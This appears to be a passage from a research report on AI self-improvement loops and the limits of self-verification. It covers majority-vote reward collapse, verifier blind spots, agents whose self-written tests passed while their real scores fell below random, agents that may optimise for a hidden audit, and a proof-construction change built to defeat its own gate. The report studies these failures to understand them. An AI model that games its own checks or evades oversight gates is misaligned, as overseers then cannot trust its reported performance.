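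Now keep only the accepted answers. There are 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% are right. If training makes the model answer the way the kept answers do, its accuracy rises from 60% to 82%. What happens in later rounds depends on whether the errors in its judgement are random or systematic:

| Rounds of filtering and training | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
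| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% |

Each check catches most of the remaining mistakes if the model's grading errors are random, but if they are systematic, the wrong answers that passed once will pass again. The filter then accepts everything, and the gap is zero even though 18% of the answers are still wrong. A model that grades itself is probably closer to the systematic case, because the same thing can mislead it twice.

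The gap can also close because the generator improves. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracked when each model could recognise a fact and when it could state it. Recognition came first. For a time, some models recognised facts far better than chance while almost never stating them correctly, but the gap usually shrank as training continued. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so they would be poor at filtering out outdated answers.

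These were simple facts, and other gaps have different causes. The gap comes from the structure of the problem in a sudoku and from taste in prose, since many people can recognise good writing that they couldn't produce.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-improvement is strongest where the check is strongest. They rank proof checkers highest and a model's unaided opinion of its own work lowest. They cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Newer systems nearly always add an outside signal, such as the result of running a program.

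### How the gains level off

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this levelling off with two equations. In the paper's training loop, a model writes several answers to each problem and scores them itself. It discards the low-scoring answers and trains on the remaining answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

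The solver's uncertainty, *U*<sub>s</sub>, is high when the model gives low probability to a typical answer of its own. The verifier's uncertainty, *U*<sub>v</sub>, is the same measure for the selected answers. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap between them, *G* = *U*<sub>s</sub> − *U*<sub>v</sub>, drives improvement in both:

d*U*<sub>s</sub>/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*)

d*U*<sub>v</sub>/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*)

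Here *t* is training time, and α and β are the rates at which the solver and the verifier improve, with α larger than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d*G*/d*t* = −(α − β)(*kG* − *b*). The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards *b*/*k*, where improvement stops. By then, the solver's uncertainty has fallen by

α/(α − β) × (*G*<sub>0</sub> − *b*/*k*),

where *G*<sub>0</sub> is the initial gap. Suppose the gap starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.1. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver's uncertainty falls by 0.4. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, it falls by 0.8, because the solver is chasing a moving target.

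The equations fit the data well. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty across ten rounds. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. But many processes with diminishing returns would fit an exponential curve, so the good fit is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Uncertainty also measures confidence, and a model can become more confident in wrong answers.

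Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. This raised final accuracy on MATH by an average of 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B. DeepSeek-V3 solved 91% of the GSM8K problems, hardly more than the 89% that both small models reached on their own, so its answers offered little room for improvement. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points depending on whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout.

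### Majority votes as labels

A model can also produce its own answer key. It answers each question many times, takes the most common answer as the label, and earns a reward for every answer that matches the label. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

For example, suppose a model answers a hard question 64 times. Six answers agree on the same wrong number, two are right, and the other 56 are wrong in different ways. The most common answer becomes the label, so the six matching answers wrongly earn a reward and the two right ones don't. The other 56 correctly earn nothing, so 87.5% of the rewards are correct. If the 63% of questions with wrong labels all look like this, and the rewards on the remaining 37% are all correct, the total is 37% + 63% × 0.875, or 92%.

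That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds. On the hard question, every answer that earns a reward is wrong, so *J* is slightly negative and training makes the popular mistake more common. If the number of right answers stays at two, the rewards change like this:

| Answers that share the mistake | Average reward | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 64 | 9% | 88% |
| 20 of 64 | 31% | 66% |
| 40 of 64 | 63% | 34% |
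| 62 of 64 | 97% | 0% |

The average reward rises because it measures agreement. Something similar happened in a training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, where the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, a model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

Majority labels can still help when training is limited to a small set of questions or to the test questions themselves (without their answers). Training on them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, although its earlier training data may have included the problems. With larger training sets, one study found that every self-generated reward tested eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

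Average accuracy can hide the damage. In another study, three models could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems after training and could newly solve only 0.7%, yet their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. Researchers have found ways to delay collapse without outside information, but these can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

### Training on the errors a verifier catches

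In a cascade, a cheap model (the student) answers every query and a stronger model checks the answers. If it rejects one, the user gets a replacement from a more capable model. Training the student on these replacements should make rejections rarer and the system cheaper to run.

Suppose the student is wrong on 30% of queries and the verifier misses a fifth of those errors. The verifier catches errors on 24% of queries, and training eliminates all of them. The errors on the other 6% pass as correct, so they never become training examples. After training, the verifier finds no errors, but users still get wrong answers on 6% of queries.

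Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) predict in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* that the student's remaining error rate will be at most about its initial error rate times the verifier's false-positive rate. The rate can be lower because training on the caught errors may also teach the student to avoid some of the missed ones.

Researchers measured a verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, on mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. When GPT-4o-mini checked GSM8K answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, it accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. As with the software tests described earlier, stronger models probably make subtler mistakes but fewer of them, so a higher false-positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach users.

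On hard MATH problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the checker cut the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers, mainly because the weak student model got 39% of these hard problems wrong. About 37 of the 46 percentage points were real errors. The other 9 points were correct answers, roughly 15% of all the correct ones, so the excessive strictness that Rajput and colleagues blame explains only a small part of the rejections.

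They also ran the full loop with a 7-billion-parameter student on GSM8K. The verifier's estimate of the share of wrong answers that users received stayed at about 3%, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. Checking a random sample of 100 answers against the answer key would almost certainly have exposed the difference.

This experiment doesn't confirm the predicted error floor, because training made the student worse with every teacher tested. Repeated training eventually broke the student's output format. The researchers suggest that the rejected answers are a bad training set for a small model because they come from the hardest problems and the corrections are in another model's style.

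The evidence for the floor comes from a simulation in which a simple program sorts items into ten categories. The student started with an error rate of 44% and the verifier missed 76% of the errors, so the predicted floor was 33%. Training on only the caught errors brought the error rate down to 25%, while training on the accepted answers as well brought it down to 30%. The verifier's estimate of the error rate was below 5%. Some floor was almost inevitable because the simulation kept the missed errors out of training by design. The 8-point drop below the prediction is more informative, since it shows that learning from caught errors can also reduce missed ones.

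### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes software can also write the tests for it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, an agent rewrote both its program and its tests. The researchers then measured the program's real score under conditions the agent couldn't see, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous move.

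In a test of seven models on five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 scored below random play on the real measure. Six of those 15 were for Pong and were barely worse than random play, scoring −21.0, the lowest possible score, compared with −20.7. The other nine are more striking. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, for example, passed all its own tests but scored zero, compared with 68 for random play.

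Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of its own tests throughout.

Two stricter rules for the agent's tests didn't help much. One let the agent make its tests harder but not easier, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models did worse on Breakout than with no rule. An agent can write harder tests for situations that rarely occur, and a new program can beat a trivial one while losing skills that the previous version had.

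Guo and colleagues' own method, SEAL, keeps the agent's tests but adds a hidden audit. The audit runs the new program and the previous one on games the agent never sees. If the new program is clearly worse, the system restores the previous program and its tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its change. The table shows average final scores on Breakout over three runs.

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | Same audit, scores revealed |
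|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than with no gate. Showing agents the audit's scores never helped and sometimes seemed to hurt, perhaps because they began to optimise for the audit. The individual figures are imprecise; Doubao's three SEAL runs, for example, spanned about 52 points.

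The case for an outside audit looks weaker in a smaller comparison. The experiments in the table didn't give each method the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test on four models with equal attempts. The average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Being able to reject a change and go back therefore provided about four-fifths of the benefit, even when the decision was based on the agent's own tests. The two comparisons give conflicting results on how useful self-written tests are, and neither has enough runs to settle the question.

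SEAL's audit is also a small sample. It once accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. In this report's terms, the gate's *J* can't exceed the total variation distance between the evidence produced by good changes and by bad ones. This distance is 0 if good and bad changes produce identical evidence and 1 if their evidence never overlaps. If it is 0.2, a gate that accepts 90% of good changes must also accept at least 70% of bad ones. Adding a new source of evidence can raise this limit, but using the same evidence more strictly can't.

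### How much outside checking helps

A fairly small amount of outside information can prevent much of the harm. Gupta and Joshi describe three examples that use majority labels:

- A system translated the majority answer into Lean and tried to prove it. Training with this check gave one model an average score of 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with true answers. The translation step wasn't perfect, since a pipeline of this kind had a precision of only 84.5%.
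- Buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the system chose which problems to label. Labelling a random 20% did not.
- A verifier that used tools had a precision of only 25% to 39%. Using its verdicts to weight the votes still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using them to discard answers made results worse.

A check can improve a vote even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only 10% of all answers are right, the odds that a given answer is right are 1 to 9. If 30% of accepted answers are right, the odds for those answers are 3 to 7, nearly four times as high, which is enough to shift a close vote towards the right answer. But discarding every rejected answer may leave so few votes that a single wrongly accepted answer decides the label.

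Rajput and colleagues also found that random checks were an inefficient way to improve training. In their simulation, checking a random 40% of items lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most checks went to items that the verifier had already judged correctly. Using four verifiers lowered it to 14% but required four times as much verification. The simulated verifiers had independent blind spots, whereas real models' errors overlap, so using several real models would probably help less.

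Checking a random sample of answers is still the best way to measure the error rate. A sample that favours suspicious answers is more useful for finding training examples, but its error rate is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest unless someone corrects for the selection.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program can correctly decide, for every possible change to an AI system, whether the change is an improvement. Any program that always reaches a decision must sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is.

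The proof constructs a change that defeats the gate. Suppose the current agent fails a task. The proposed replacement first runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts it, the replacement deliberately fails the task. If the gate rejects it, the replacement succeeds. The gate is wrong in both cases. (A standard theorem in computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

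The theorem assumes that the gate must handle every possible program, that a program may run for any length of time before succeeding, and that a proposed change can run or predict the gate. The problem remains if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list rather than judge every proposal, or if it is randomised and can be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a change that defeats the gate, but such a change still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult people.

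Setting limits on the loop removes the impossibility. The gate needs a maximum number of proposals and time limits for generating and testing each one. It can then test every proposal and choose one that scores better than the current agent within the test's time limit. The change that would defeat the gate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than any single test allows.

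This restores the guarantee only for the time-limited score. In an example from Moser and colleagues, the first agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is zero. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can do has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate correctly accepts every update based on the score it is given. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

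Most practical loops have time limits and finite budgets, so this kind of drift is a more realistic concern than a program that contradicts its gate. The impossibility result applies to any fully automatic check, including one written outside the system.

Another approach is to accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement. If the proof system is sound, this approach never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones.

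Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a related limit on safety checks that rely on statistical evidence. Suppose a gate scores proposed changes, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones on average. If the gate's false-positive rates over a million proposals must add up to no more than 1, it would accept only about 87 of a million safe changes. A gate that could prove half the safe changes safe would accept 500,000.

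That calculation depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. With a difference of four standard deviations instead of one, the same formula gives about 226,000 accepted changes. Scrivens demonstrated the proof-based approach on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by accepting only changes that stayed within a region around a known safe version. The method accepted 35% of safe changes, but its guarantee relied on estimates of how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters.

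### Will hard-to-check work hold AI back?

The loops above stall or collapse when they run out of reliable outside evidence. People disagree about how much this will slow progress on work such as strategy, research judgement and creative writing, where that evidence is hard to get.

As the first section mentioned, Todd expects a lag of only a couple of years. He argues that AI isn't necessarily improving slowly at the tasks that are harder for it. One of his examples is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and models are graded on how closely their scores match the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

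In another benchmark, models design machine-learning experiments and are scored on how much computing power they need to reach a given result. Models began to improve faster on it around the start of 2026. Todd links this to a wider acceleration in AI research that the evaluation organisation METR assessed in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covered well-specified tasks, so it isn't direct evidence about hard-to-check ones.

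Todd also gives three reasons why weak checks might not matter much. The usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, although they take longer. Skills learned on easily checked tasks can carry over to others. A more efficient learning algorithm is probably easy to verify, so AI might discover one that needs less feedback.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 podcast interview, presents the opposing view. Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that AI's recent leaps are concentrated in tasks like mathematics and coding, where a model can try a problem repeatedly and check each answer. Running a café has no equivalent check, and an AI that learned the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. Ord also thinks that progress could flatten as research becomes more complex, even if AI can do all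 of it. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a century away.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, more specifically expects models to level off at research because the goal is too broad to optimise directly, and overall progress to look more linear than exponential. Agents are already good at improving one number, such as a model's test loss, but a better number doesn't always mean a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once.

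Some apparent barriers may come from how people measure progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing for a pass-or-fail check to grade, and the task might have looked unverifiable. More detailed measurement showed steady progress long before any model was useful. This is only one task, but it supports Todd's point that poor performance is different from slow improvement.

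Todd's examples show fast progress so far, but they are weaker evidence that progress will continue to expert level and beyond. Several measure popularity, such as readers' preferences between pieces of writing and the market share of AI-written books. LMCA uses experts' own scores as the standard, so it can show that a model agrees with experts but not that the model reasons better than they do.

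The café example also depends on how much a model must learn from its own failures. A person doesn't need to run 100,000 cafés to learn the business, and a model that can apply lessons from accounting, simulations and other people's records might not either. If skills carry over well, occasional real-world results could be enough to correct the model's mistakes, much as a few outside labels prevented collapse in the majority-vote experiments. If they don't, each new kind of work will need its own expensive feedback. LMCA offers an early test, because its scores by mid-2028 should differ depending on whether Todd's trend continues or they plateau below expert level.
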